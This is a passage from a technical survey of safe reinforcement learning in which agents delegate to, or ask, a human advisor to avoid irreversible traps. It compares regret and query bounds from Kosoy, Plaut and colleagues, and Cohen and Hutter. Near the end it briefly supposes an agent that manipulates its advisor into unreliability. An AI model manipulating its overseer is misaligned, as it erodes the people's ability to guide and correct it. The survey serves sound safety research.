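A sane advisor can still be bad at the task. If a robot can bring any of ten snacks and none does lasting harm, an advisor who chooses at random is sane for any ε below 0.1. A robot that always delegated would bring random snacks forever. To achieve low regret, the robot must therefore learn from the advisor which actions are safe and then choose among them better than the advisor does.

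### When to act and when to delegate

Kosoy's algorithm is a version of posterior sampling, in which an agent repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random according to its belief and acts as if that hypothesis were true. It works as follows:

1. At the start of every interval of T steps, draw a hypothesis from the current belief and adopt a policy that is optimal under it.
2. Before each step, check the planned action against every remaining hypothesis. If all of them give the advisor some chance of taking this action in this state, take it. Otherwise, delegate.
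3. Update the belief using the new state and, after a delegation, the advisor's action.
4. Discard every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If this removes the hypothesis drawn in step 1, take any action that passes the check until the interval ends, and delegate if there is none.

The check works because a sane advisor never takes a trap action. If the advisor might take an action under every remaining hypothesis, and the true hypothesis is among them, the action can't lead into a trap.

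Suppose a robot can reach the kitchen by a slow lift or a steep ramp. Under hypothesis A, the ramp is safe and the advisor uses it 20% of the time. Under hypothesis B, the robot would tip over on the ramp and break, and the advisor always takes the lift. When the robot draws B, it takes the lift by itself, because the advisor might do so under either hypothesis. When it draws A, it wants to use the ramp but has to delegate, because the advisor would never use the ramp under B.

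If the advisor takes the ramp even once, the robot rules out B and can use the ramp from then on. Each time the advisor takes the lift, A becomes less likely, and its probability falls from 0.5 to 0.44 after one delegation and below 0.01 after 21. With η = 0.01, the robot then discards A and stops asking. If the ramp is in fact safe, there is about a 0.9% chance that the advisor will avoid it 21 times in a row, causing the robot to miss out on a useful shortcut.

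Discarding hypotheses lets the robot take calculated risks. If it never discarded any, one far-fetched hypothesis under which an action is unsafe could make it delegate every time it would otherwise take that action. But the robot may discard the true hypothesis, which in other environments could lead it into a trap. The probability of discarding the true hypothesis is at most η(N − 1), or 0.9% with ten hypotheses and η = 0.001.

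The robot doesn't need to delegate very often. It delegates only when the remaining hypotheses disagree about what the advisor might do, so the advisor's choice is informative on average. The initial uncertainty, measured as entropy, is ln N, and each delegation reduces it by at least an amount proportional to ηε in expectation. As long as the robot hasn't discarded the true hypothesis, the expected number of delegations is at most proportional to ln N/(ηε).

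### How large the regret is

With a discount factor γ, rewards matter over a horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps. Kosoy proves that the regret grows at most as the horizon to the power 3/4, and the typical number of delegations at most as the horizon to the power 1/4. At 1 − γ = 10⁻⁸, the horizon is about 100 million steps. Ignoring constant factors, the bounds are about 1 million steps of reward for the regret, or 1% of the total, and about 100 for the typical number of delegations.

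This regret is measured against the optimal policy in the true environment, not the advisor's policy. A robot can therefore approach the best possible performance even if the advisor helping it rarely achieves that performance.

The powers come from balancing four kinds of loss. Kosoy sets η proportional to (1 − γ)^(1/4) and T proportional to (1 − γ)^(−1/4), which in this example gives η = 0.01 and T = 100:

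| Source of loss | Share of the total reward | At 1 − γ = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| Discarding the true hypothesis | η | 0.01 |
| Ending an interval in a worse state than necessary | 1/T | 0.01 |
| Following a wrong hypothesis during an interval | √((1 − γ)T/η) | 0.01 |
| Delegating instead of following the chosen policy | (1 − γ)T/η² | 0.01 |

Longer intervals would reduce the second loss but increase the third and fourth. A lower threshold would make the robot less likely to discard the truth, but the robot would also have to delegate more.

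The bound on delegations holds only with high probability. Ignoring constants again, the probability of more than K delegations is at most 0.01 + 100/K, which is 0.02 for K = 10,000. The 0.01 covers the case in which the robot has discarded the truth, after which nothing limits how often it delegates.

These figures also leave out the number of hypotheses, N. Ignoring logarithms, both bounds grow as N^(3/2). With ten hypotheses, the regret in the example is about 32 times larger, so the robot could lose a third of its reward. With 22 or more, the bound exceeds the total reward and is uninformative. If the robot is unsure about 20 independent yes-or-no facts, it needs about a million hypotheses, and the bound becomes informative only when the horizon exceeds roughly 10³⁶ steps.

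If the advisor's chance of taking the best action falls by a factor of 10,000, the regret bound rises by at most a factor of 10, although the number of delegations can rise by a factor of 1,000. These comparisons apply once γ is close enough to 1, and Kosoy's condition on γ becomes stricter as ε falls. The designer must also choose η and T in advance for a particular γ.

### Asking what would happen

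An advisor's action shows the learner one safe action. The learner could also ask about an action it is considering. *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard, Mann and colleagues, 2019) lets the learner specify a policy and request a roll-out, a record of what happens when that policy runs. A robot at the top of the ramp could request a roll-out of driving down, and an engineer could produce it with a spare robot or a simulator.

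The algorithm requests roll-outs only when it needs them. In a large class of environments with traps, its "active regret" after T steps grows as √T, and the number of steps in the roll-outs grows as log T. Over 100 million steps, √T is 10,000 and log T is about 18, ignoring constants. The algorithm chooses the policies for the roll-outs itself, so active regret doesn't measure its performance against an advisor's. In grid-world experiments, it did better than R-Max and UCRL, two standard methods that explore by assuming the best about whatever they haven't tried.

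The constants in these bounds depend on the environment. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that the constants include a parameter γ*, which roughly measures how bad an irreversible action can be. In the worst case, γ* makes both the regret and the number of roll-outs grow in proportion to T, so the guarantee is weakest where mistakes are most serious.

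### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell wanted a guarantee that holds even when actions are as bad as possible. They treat each payoff as the probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, in one round. The agent aims to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds.

The product reveals risks that an average would hide. A robot with a 99.9% chance of surviving each round loses only 0.001 per round compared with a perfectly safe one. But its chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

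The agent in this model can ask a mentor, who follows a fixed policy. If it asks, it sees the mentor's action and receives the payoff of that action. The mentor need not be optimal, and the reference for regret is the mentor's own performance:

regret = (mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe) − (agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe).

If the mentor is certain to survive, the robot above has a regret of 0.63. Plaut and colleagues want the total regret, not just the average per round, to approach zero as T grows. They also want the agent to ask in a shrinking share of rounds. The agent never observes its payoffs, because in practice one sees whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

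### Why asking is not always enough

Seeing what the mentor does in one situation is useful only if it tells the agent something about others. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is nearly as safe as asking again. For situations x and x′, a mentor policy π and a payoff function μ,

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

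The left side is the change in the chance of survival if the agent in x copies the mentor's action from x′. The number L sets how quickly advice becomes unreliable with distance. If L is 0.5 and the situations are 0.02 apart, copying the action reduces the chance of survival by at most 0.01.

In an example from Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer, so a doctor's decision about one is a good guide to the other. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, the assumption requires a description that places the two spots further apart than size alone does. The agent doesn't need to know this description or the value of L, but it must be able to measure how far a new situation is from those it has already asked about.

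Even with local generalization, an agent that asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would always avoid. Plaut and colleagues prove this with an example in which each situation is a number drawn at random between 0 and 1. They divide this range into many sections, each with one safe action and one slightly dangerous one. Advice about one section reveals nothing about the others. The dangerous action is harmless at the edges of a section and worst in the middle, so the risk changes gradually, as local generalization requires.

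For example, with a million rounds, 10,000 sections, L = 1 and 1,000 questions, the agent has to guess in 9,000 sections even if every question is about a different section. On average, it guesses wrong in half of them. The dangerous action carries a risk of at most 0.00005 per round and 0.000025 on average, but the agent takes it about 450,000 times, so its chance of surviving all of them is roughly e^(−11.25), or 0.001%.

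The number of sections must lie between the number of questions and the number of rounds. If there were fewer sections than questions, the agent could ask about all of them. If there were as many sections as rounds, each mistake would be so small that the agent would have a reasonable chance of surviving even if it always chose wrongly.

### When the mentor's policy is learnable

The impossibility result relies on a mentor whose policy can switch between actions arbitrarily often. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that this policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. One measure of complexity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of situations on which the policies in the class can produce every combination of two actions. For example, the rules of the form "deliver if the battery is above some level, otherwise recharge" have a VC dimension of 1,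 because no such rule delivers at 20% and recharges at 80%.

With this measure, situations must also be reasonably spread out. Otherwise, an adversary could keep picking battery levels where the learner is still unsure and make it guess every time. The alternative is to assume a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes even such an adversary can force.

The algorithm combines two rules. The first is a version of Hedge, a standard method that gives each candidate policy a weight, follows policies in proportion to their weights, and lowers the weight of any policy that disagrees with the mentor. To detect disagreement, the agent asks the mentor at random in a small share of rounds. The second rule makes the agent ask whenever the situation is unfamiliar, meaning that the mentor has not taken the proposed action in any sufficiently similar situation the agent has asked about.

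Hedge limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the familiarity rule limits the harm from each one. If the agent makes 1,000 mistakes and each reduces its chance of survival by at most 0.00001, the total reduction is at most 0.01.

For situations that need n numbers to describe, the regret is at most of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions at most of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors. At a million rounds and n = 1, these bounds come to 0.01 and 100,000, which means questions in a tenth of the rounds. At n = 10, they come to 0.52 and about 720,000. The guarantee still holds, but with questions in most rounds and a large possible difference in survival.

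In this model, the agent can learn to avoid catastrophe whenever it could have learned the mentor's policy in a world without catastrophes. This requires local generalization. If every departure from the mentor's action were fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, which Plaut and colleagues prove is impossible even for some classes with a finite VC dimension.

### From staying safe to earning reward

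A robot that avoids catastrophe may still fail to deliver any coffee. The 2024 paper leaves open whether an agent in an MDP with traps and no resets can also earn nearly as much reward as its mentor while asking for help less and less often. Plaut and colleagues answer yes in 2025, even for infinitely many states. Kosoy assumes finitely many states, as do Maillard and colleagues, but a robot in a real office will probably never see exactly the same state twice.

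Regret is again the mentor's total reward minus the agent's, where the two start from the same state and run separately. If the mentor goes to "Heaven" and the agent to "Hell", the agent's regret includes all the reward it loses afterwards.

The proof has three reductions, each of which turns an algorithm for an easier problem into one for a harder problem:

1. Start with a learner that sees the mentor's action after every round. Let it ask at random k times on average, and show it only those rounds. The bound on its mistakes rises by a factor of at most T/k, apart from the effect of having fewer rounds to learn from.
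2. Make the learner ask whenever the nearest relevant situation is more than a distance r away. Each remaining mistake then reduces its chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most Lr.
3. Use the same algorithm in the MDP. If the total risk in the second step is small, the agent will probably reach states about as good as the mentor's, and so earn about as much reward.

For example, let T = 10⁸, n = 1 and L = 1, and assume that a learner seeing every answer makes at most one mistake. The agent asks about 10⁶ times at random, so the bound on its expected mistakes is 100. With r = 0.0001, these mistakes create a total risk of at most 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01. A 1% risk of losing up to 10⁸ steps of reward is an expected loss of up to 10⁶ steps, and the 100 mistakes themselves add very little.

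The third reduction works because the agent never uses rewards or payoffs, only the mentor's answers. Its behaviour therefore doesn't depend on the payoff function used to judge it, and the safety guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues choose one that represents the probabilities of moving to particular states.

The regret has two parts. Action-based regret compares the agent's actions with what the mentor would have done in the same states. State-based regret measures how much worse the agent's states are than the ones the mentor would have reached. The forgiving definition of regret leaves out state-based regret, which includes the loss from a trap.

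Both the regret and the number of questions are at most of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), apart from logarithms and constants:

| Numbers needed to describe a state | Growth of regret and questions | At T = 10⁸ | Steps until both fall to 1% of T |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 1 | T^(3/4) | 10⁶, or 1% of T | 10⁸ |
| n = 10 | T^(21/22) | 4.3 × 10⁷, or 43% of T | 10⁴⁴ |

With n = 10, the agent would need far more steps than any robot could take. Plaut and colleagues attribute this to the number of questions needed to cover a space with many dimensions. They note that Ortner and Ryabko obtained a regret bound with the same exponent in 2012 for infinite-state environments where every mistake is recoverable, so the slow rate doesn't seem to result from mistakes being irreversible. An initial set of recorded examples could lessen the problem, since the agent wouldn't have to learn everything by asking.

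For n = 1, the regret grows with the horizon at the same rate as Kosoy's, but the agent asks on the order of 10⁶ questions instead of 10². Kosoy's agent needs fewer because it starts with a finite list of complete hypotheses, one of which is true. The agent of Plaut and colleagues doesn't need such a list, but it has to know the class of policies that includes the mentor's.

### How good the advisor has to be

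The guarantees also differ when the advisor has a bad habit. Suppose an advisor always takes the slow lift, although the ramp is safe. An agent that follows Plaut and colleagues' method learns to take the lift and has almost no regret, because regret is measured against the advisor's behavior. Kosoy's theorem doesn't cover this advisor because the advisor never takes the best action. If the advisor uses the ramp one time in twenty, Kosoy's agent can learn that it is safe and then use it every time.

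Kosoy's agent can improve on its advisor in this way because it knows how much reward each state gives, an assumption that Kosoy's results from 2017 had done without. The agents of Plaut and colleagues don't learn from rewards, so they have no basis for deciding that the ramp is better. (The assistance regret described earlier uses yet another reference, the best fixed pair of rules for both players.)

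An advisor who occasionally enters a trap is a more serious problem. Kosoy's agent treats every action the advisor might take as safe, so such an advisor could teach it to do something fatal. Plaut and colleagues' bounds still hold, but they guarantee only that the agent will be almost as safe as the mentor. If the mentor has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, an agent with nearly zero regret may have about the same chance. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better not to use AI for an application if nobody can provide a mentor who is almost always safe.

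Plaut and colleagues don't consider their algorithm ready for practical use. It has to build a large set of candidate policies, which takes a lot of computation. It also needs to see the complete state and measure distances perfectly. Recognising unfamiliar situations reliably is an unsolved problem. If the robot mistakes a wet ramp for the dry one it asked about last week, it won't ask again, and the proven limit on damage no longer applies.

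People can also become cautious without a mentor. Plaut and colleagues give the example of someone who survives serious food poisoning and is more careful about food afterwards. Their model doesn't capture this kind of learning, because its agent learns only from what the mentor does.

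## Advised learning in general environments

An agent can apply an advisor's earlier answer only if it can tell that the situation is the same, or nearly so. Kosoy's 2019 agent knows which state it is in, and the agent of Plaut and colleagues can measure how far a new state is from earlier ones. An office robot can't always do either, because what happens next may depend on past events that it can't see by looking around the room. For example, the coffee machine might break down after every 500th cup, or a visitor might leave if the robot offers her a drink that she refused three weeks ago.

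In a general environment, the probability of the next observation may depend on every earlier action and observation. Treating the whole history as the state would make the environment an MDP, but no state would occur twice, so an agent that learns by revisiting states would learn nothing.

The agents in this section instead start with a list of hypotheses, one of which must be true. Each hypothesis describes the whole environment or the whole advisor. The list can be infinite, as long as its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as all computer programs can.

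### When only the advisor knows the reward

*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2017) studies an agent that knows neither the environment nor the reward, and an advisor who knows both. Delegation works as in the 2019 paper, but the agent never sees a reward.

Each hypothesis specifies an environment, a reward function and a policy for the advisor. The discount factor is e^(−1/t), so rewards matter over a horizon of about t steps. Kosoy scales values so that earning the maximum reward forever is worth 1, so the reward from a single step is worth about 1/t.

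The advisor may make mistakes, but must make them less often the more they lose. After a history h, let V(h) be the value of the best policy and Q(h,a) the value of taking action a and then following the best policy. An advisor with reliability β satisfies

P(a | h) ≤ exp(−β[V(h) − Q(h,a)]) × P(likeliest action | h).

If a is itself the likeliest action, this can hold only if Q(h,a) equals V(h). The advisor's likeliest action must therefore be optimal.

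Kosoy proves that if β grows faster than t^(2/3), then for each t there is a policy whose average reward approaches the best possible as t grows, whichever hypothesis is true. A Bayesian agent that gives every hypothesis a positive prior probability and maximises its expected reward also achieves this.

For example, suppose t is 1 million and β is 100,000. The advisor may choose an action that wastes one step up to about 90% (e^(−0.1)) as often as its most likely action. For a trap that permanently halves the reward, the limit is e^(−50,000), so the advisor must almost never choose one.

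Kosoy gives an example in which the agent has three actions. If the agent is an office robot, the first action could be bringing the right drink, which earns a reward of 1, and the second could be bringing the wrong drink, which earns 0. The third sends the robot down the stairs, after which it earns nothing. The robot doesn't know which action is which, so it has six hypotheses.

With the numbers above, the least reliable advisor allowed brings the right drink 52.5% of the time, so a robot that always delegated would earn only about half the available reward. Over 10,000 delegations, or 1% of the horizon, this advisor brings the right drink about 5,250 times and the wrong one about 4,750 times. The difference is five standard deviations, so the robot can identify the right action and repeat it. If β were only 10,000, which is t^(2/3), the expected difference would be half a standard deviation,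 and the robot could easily pick the wrong drink.

### How delegation fits into a CIRL game

Kosoy describes this setting as a special case of CIRL. The terms correspond as follows:

| CIRL game | Delegation with a hidden reward |
|---|---|
| World state, which both players see | The history of actions and observations |
| Machine's actions | The ordinary actions, plus delegation |
| Human's actions | The ordinary actions, which count only after a delegation |
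| Reward parameter θ, which only the human sees | Which hypothesis is true |
| Reward function | The reward for each history under that hypothesis |
| Transition probabilities, which both players know | The environment, which only the advisor knows |
| Prior | The agent's initial belief about the hypotheses |
| Discount factor γ | e^(−1/t) |
| Human's policy, which the game leaves open | The advisor's policy, which each hypothesis specifies |

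In a CIRL game, θ affects only the reward, but here the true hypothesis also determines the transition probabilities. Kosoy's description is therefore accurate only if we extend the definition of CIRL to let θ affect transitions, as goals do in Fern and colleagues' older model.

The difference in the last row is more important. The human in a CIRL game can choose how to teach, while Kosoy's advisor follows a rule that the agent takes as given. If the worker in the drinks example chose her actions to inform the robot, she would bring the right drink every time. A robot that knew this would need to delegate only once instead of 10,000 times.

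Kosoy's condition allows such a perfectly reliable advisor, but it excludes some good teachers. In the paperclip game, a person with θ = 0.49 should make one paperclip and one staple. Two staples are worth slightly more, but making one of each teaches the robot to make 50 of each. Kosoy's condition evaluates her action as if the best policy would follow whichever action she took. By that standard, her most likely action is a mistake, so she fails the condition no matter how much she would have lost by teaching badly.

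### Why the advisor's choices are informative

For a finite list of N hypotheses, Kosoy's proof uses a simple algorithm:

1. Start with equal probabilities, update them after every observation and every action by the advisor, and discard any hypothesis whose probability falls to t^(−1/3) or below.
2. For each available action, calculate the expected loss V − Q, averaged over the remaining hypotheses.
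3. If the smallest expected loss is below t^(−1/3)/β, take that action. Otherwise, delegate.

This rule keeps the agent out of traps unless it has discarded the true hypothesis. In the example, t^(−1/3) is 0.01, and the agent acts only if it expects to lose less than 0.0000001. If an action would permanently cost half of the maximum reward under even one remaining hypothesis, its expected loss is at least 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so the agent won't take it.

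When the agent delegates, every action has a noticeable expected loss, so no single action is optimal under all the remaining hypotheses. The advisor's most likely action must then differ between hypotheses, which makes her choice informative. Each delegation reduces the agent's uncertainty on average by at least an amount proportional to t^(−2/3). By the same entropy argument as in the 2019 paper, the expected number of delegations is therefore at most proportional to t^(2/3) ln N.

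The growth condition on β follows from adding up the losses. Acting alone for about t steps loses at most about t × t^(−1/3)/β, or t^(2/3)/β. Each delegation loses at most an amount proportional to 1/β, and these losses also add up to at most about t^(2/3)/β. Both totals vanish if β grows faster than t^(2/3).

The probability of discarding the true hypothesis is at most (N − 1)t^(−1/3) on average, or 5% in the drinks example. The constants are so large that, with three actions, six hypotheses and β = t, the bound on the average loss is smaller than the total reward only when the horizon exceeds about 48 million steps. For an infinite list of hypotheses, Kosoy proves that the loss approaches zero but not how quickly.

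### Settling for a sane advisor

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (2017), Kosoy relaxed this condition to require only the sane advisor of the 2019 paper, who avoids traps and sometimes takes an optimal action. In return, Kosoy assumed that the agent observes the reward, which was previously hidden, and that the environment is a finite MDP rather than a general environment.

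The robot must observe the reward because a sane advisor's habits may not reveal it. Suppose an advisor brings a worker tea on 19 mornings out of 20 and coffee on the other. This would be sane whether the worker prefers tea or coffee, as long as neither drink does lasting harm. The robot can't tell which she prefers unless it sees the reward.

The proof divides time into intervals and treats each one almost like a separate episode. It relies on the environment being a finite MDP, where an action that isn't a trap can lose the agent only a limited amount of reward, however long the horizon is. In a general environment, recovering from each mistake could take twice as long as recovering from the one before. Kosoy expected the result to extend to many other environments, but not to all.

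The regret bound also grows slightly faster with the number of steps n, as n^(3/4) instead of n^(2/3). Over a million steps, ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 steps of reward instead of 10,000.

The theorem also covers non-ergodic MDPs, in which an agent can't always get back to where it was. A reader objected that it seemed to cover only ergodic ones, because part of the proof discards states that can't be reached from the start. But that step keeps every state the agent can reach, including those it can't return from, such as the bottom of the stairs for a robot that starts at the top and can't climb back up.

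### A pessimist with an advisor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, return to general environments but let the agent observe its reward. The agent has one list of hypotheses about the environment and another about the advisor, whom they call a mentor. They assume that the advisor's policy is on the second list, but nothing about her competence.

The agent is pessimistic about what it doesn't know. At a pessimism level of 95%, it selects environments in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until they make up more than 95% of its belief. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across these environments.

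A pessimistic agent has little reason to explore, so it also needs a rule for when to let the advisor act. It samples one environment and one advisor policy from its beliefs and calculates how much reward that policy would get in that environment. The agent lets the advisor act if this reward exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if no policy has a worst-case reward above zero.

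Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of asking the advisor approaches zero and that the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as good as the advisor's. The agent's policy can be better if, for example, the advisor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and another worth 1/2. In the long run, the agent will choose the better action more than half the time.

This comparison starts from the agent's current situation, so it ignores the loss from entering a trap, as does the forgiving definition of regret described earlier. A separate theorem, about events that have never happened before, covers protection against traps.

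Suppose a robot has never cut the power to the server room, and its designers never thought to forbid this. One of its hypotheses matches the true environment exactly until the power goes off, after which all rewards are zero. While the power stays on, this hypothesis and the true one predict the same observations, so no evidence can favour one over the other. A sufficiently pessimistic robot will keep taking the zero-reward hypothesis seriously and will not cut the power by itself.

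If p is the pessimism level and w is the prior probability of this bad hypothesis, the probability that the robot is ever the first to cause the event is at most

(1 − p)/w.

For w = 0.000001, a guarantee of 99% requires a pessimism level of 99.999999%. The designers don't have to describe the event, and the advisor doesn't have to recognise it as dangerous. However, the list of environments must include the bad hypothesis, and the protection ends once the event has happened, even if the advisor caused it.

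None of the performance results gives the time the agent needs. Cohen and Hutter write that they know of no finite performance bounds for general environments, apart from bounds on how well an agent predicts the results of its own policy. They add that traps make regret bounds impossible in general. Kosoy's strong assumption about the advisor does make one possible for finite lists. Cohen and Hutter provide an algorithm that approximates their agent, but it is practical only for very simple lists.

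### Imitation without restarts

An agent can also try to imitate the advisor without using rewards. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) gives an algorithm for this in general environments. The algorithm needs a list of hypotheses about the advisor's policy but none about the environment.

The agent keeps the policies that are reasonably probable given what it has seen. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these policies assigns to that action. It asks with the remaining probability, which is zero if the policies agree. Suppose one policy brings coffee 70% of the time and tea 30%, while another brings each half the time. The agent then brings coffee with probability 0.5 and tea with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.2.

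Given a parameter α, the agent keeps each policy whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that policy and all likelier ones. If the advisor's true policy has prior probability w, the chance that the agent ever drops it is at most α/w. For w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, this bound is 1%.

Cohen and colleagues then bound how often the agent asks. If q is the probability of asking in a given step and |A| is the number of actions, the expected sum of q³ over all steps is at most

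|A| α^(−3) (24/w + 12).

This sum is finite, so q must approach zero, although the total number of questions may be infinite. As long as the true policy stays among those the agent keeps, the agent's own choices also converge to the advisor's.

Similar choices can lead to different outcomes, because one early difference could change everything that follows. The algorithm limits this effect. If the true policy is among those the agent keeps, the agent never assigns an action more than its probability under the true policy, and asking adds at most q times that probability, so no action is more than 1 + q times as likely as it would be with the advisor in charge. These factors multiply over time, so the agent has to start asking less often soon enough to keep their product small.

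Cohen and colleagues use the bound on the number of questions to prove that events extremely unlikely under the advisor remain unlikely under the agent. The proof requires the environment to respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. If an event is impossible under the advisor, the agent can cause it only after dropping the true policy.

For other rare events, the numerical bound is very weak. With two actions, w = 0.5, α = 0.05 and just 100 steps, the bound on an event's probability falls below 1 only if the event's probability under the advisor is less than about 10^(−920).

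The algorithm did much better in a simulation where an agent recommended restaurants to three demanding clients of a travel agency. Clients would leave if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. The agent started with about half a million hypotheses. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked an average of 487 questions per run, and no client ever left. Clients wanted a recommendation in three-eighths of the steps, and the agent asked a question in about 4% of those. In this simulation, the factor α^(−3) alone is 10^42, so the theorem greatly overestimates the number of questions needed.

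The tastes were also simple, and the list included the true ones. Cohen and colleagues consider it unrealistic in many applications to assume that the list includes the true ones, because a model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person. The algorithm can at least run on a computer if every program on the list finishes quickly.

### Were there few theorems, and only for MDPs?

Kosoy's 2017 post introducing delegation with a hidden reward cited Clouse's dissertation as a study of a similar setting. Kosoy wrote that the literature seemed to contain few theoretical results and to focus almost entirely on MDPs, and asked readers for corrections.

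The first claim is reasonable for learners that delegate single steps, but it omits earlier results if we include learning from demonstrations. Walsh and colleagues bounded the number of demonstrations in 2011, and Amin, Jiang and Singh bounded the number of surprises in 2017. Cohen and colleagues also review several earlier theorems about imitation. Syed and Schapire showed in 2010 that if a program predicts a demonstrator's actions with error rate ε, imitating those predictions loses at most on the order of √ε in reward. Ross and colleagues showed in 2011 how to build an imitator from any online learner whose average error approaches zero.

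In 2014, Judah and colleagues came closer to Clouse's setting with an imitator that chooses when to ask. For episodes of T steps and an error rate of ε, it needs on the order of T log(T³/ε) answers, while Syed and Schapire's method needs T³/ε. With 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, that is about 1,800 answers compared with 100 million, ignoring constants.

The second claim is closer to the truth, but a more accurate dividing line is whether the learner can restart, not whether the environment is an MDP. Syed and Schapire assume nothing about the environment except that the learner can start again in an identical copy. All the imitation theorems that Cohen and colleagues review need such restarts. A driving program has them if it gets a new car after every crash, but not if it has only one car. Kosoy overstated the need for restarts by writing that standard regret bounds apply only to episodes,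 since bounds for communicating environments don't require restarts.

The first claim is now out of date, since several theorems about advisors have appeared since 2017. Most work still assumes an MDP, however. Cohen and Hutter found in 2020 that virtually all earlier attempts to make reinforcement learners avoid unspecified failures assumed a finite-state Markov environment. Plaut and colleagues' 2025 theorem allows infinitely many states but also assumes an MDP.

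The table compares the main results. T is the number of steps, t is the horizon and n is the number of values needed to describe a state.

| Result | Environment | Who observes the reward | What the advisor must satisfy | Reference for regret | Limit on queries | Can it be computed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walsh and colleagues | MDP with restarts | Learner | Can demonstrate from the learner's starting state | Teacher's policy | Polynomial number of demonstrations | Yes, if the learner can plan in its model |
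| Amin, Jiang and Singh | Series of known MDPs | Person; the machine knows part of it | Corrects every serious error with an optimal demonstration | Best policy for each task | About d² log(d/ε) surprises for d unknown preferences | Yes |
| Kosoy, hidden reward | General | Advisor only | Likeliest action is optimal; costly mistakes are very rare | Best policy | About t^(2/3) for a finite list | Not addressed; requires planning over whole histories |
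| Kosoy, sane advisor | Finite MDP, no restarts | Agent | Avoids traps and sometimes acts optimally | Best policy | Typically about t^(1/4) | Yes, for a finite list |
| Cohen and Hutter | General | Agent | Policy is on the list | Advisor's policy from the current position, in the limit | Probability of asking approaches zero | Approximately, for very simple lists |
| Cohen and colleagues | General | Nobody needs to | Policy is on the list | Advisor's behaviour, not reward | Finite sum of q³ | Yes, with a list of fast programs |
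| Plaut and colleagues | MDP with infinitely many states, no restarts | Agent doesn't use it | Learnable policy that carries over to similar states | Advisor's policy | About T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | Yes, but with a lot of computation |

### An advisor who never enters a trap

The main objection to Kosoy's theorems is that perhaps nobody can meet the conditions they place on the advisor. Kosoy agrees that these conditions are unrealistic for people. Replies to the objection concern how much of what the theorems assume about the advisor is avoidable.

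One reader pointed out that if the advisor in the hidden-reward theorem has any positive probability of entering a trap, the agent should eventually enter one too. Kosoy replied that the theorem requires this probability to shrink as the horizon grows, so an advisor must be more careful when more of the future is at stake.

A real person's error rate won't fall just because a designer chooses a longer horizon, so an advisor who is good enough for a short horizon may not be good enough for a long one. Suppose an advisor makes a fatal mistake on average once per million delegated steps, and the agent delegates t^(2/3) times over t steps. Over a million steps, the agent delegates 10,000 times and the risk of a fatal mistake is 1%. Over a billion steps, it delegates a million times and the risk rises to 63%.

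Kosoy also argues that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. As in the earlier example with actions a and b, someone has to supply knowledge that the agent can't safely gain by itself.

Kosoy also extends the theorem to an advisor who is uncertain about the environment and acts almost rationally given their beliefs. The agent then does about as well, on average over those beliefs, as the best policy given them. If the advisor is 99.9% sure that a ramp is safe and thinks the shortcut is worth the risk, the agent may take the ramp, and it will break if the advisor was wrong. Kosoy considers this the most that designers can reasonably expect, since they would otherwise have to act on the same beliefs themselves.

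This version requires the agent to treat the advisor's beliefs as calibrated. When the advisor is 99.9% sure of something, the agent's prior must also give it a probability of 99.9%. An overconfident advisor could therefore make the agent overconfident too.

An advisor can avoid a danger without understanding it. Cohen and Hutter note that someone watching an agent may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if we would trust that person never to take those actions. For example, a worker may not know that a balcony is too weak to hold a robot, but if she never sends the robot there and it learns from her choices, it will stay off the balcony.

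But Kosoy's conditions apply after every possible history, including ones the advisor would never have caused. If the robot reaches the balcony by a route the worker never uses, her habits may no longer be safe. An imitator is less exposed to this problem, because it tries to keep events close to those the advisor would have caused.

The advisor may also stop being reliable, for example if someone takes over the communication channel or the agent manipulates her. Both of Kosoy's 2017 theorems allow such "corrupt" states, as long as the agent can avoid them without losing much reward. In the hidden-reward version, the advisor must act as if the agent would do the worst possible thing once she was corrupted. Kosoy calls this assumption much too strong, since an agent that has already learned a lot might recognise the corruption and carry on without her.

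Emergencies create a different problem because if a disaster could strike at any moment, every delay reduces the expected long-run reward. A sane advisor would then have to respond optimally at once, leaving the agent little to contribute. In later work from 2017, Kosoy therefore divided the uncorrupted states of an MDP into safe and dangerous ones. The advisor must still be sane in safe states but may lose some long-run value in dangerous ones.

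In Kosoy's example, averting a disaster requires a plan of n yes-or-no choices. Carrying out a wrong plan causes the disaster, which can also strike at any step with probability about n^(−5). The advisor can recognise the right plan with some reliability once it is complete, and almost never approves a wrong one, but can only search for the right plan at random. The agent has a limited list of candidate plans, and can assemble one and let the advisor decide whether to carry it out.

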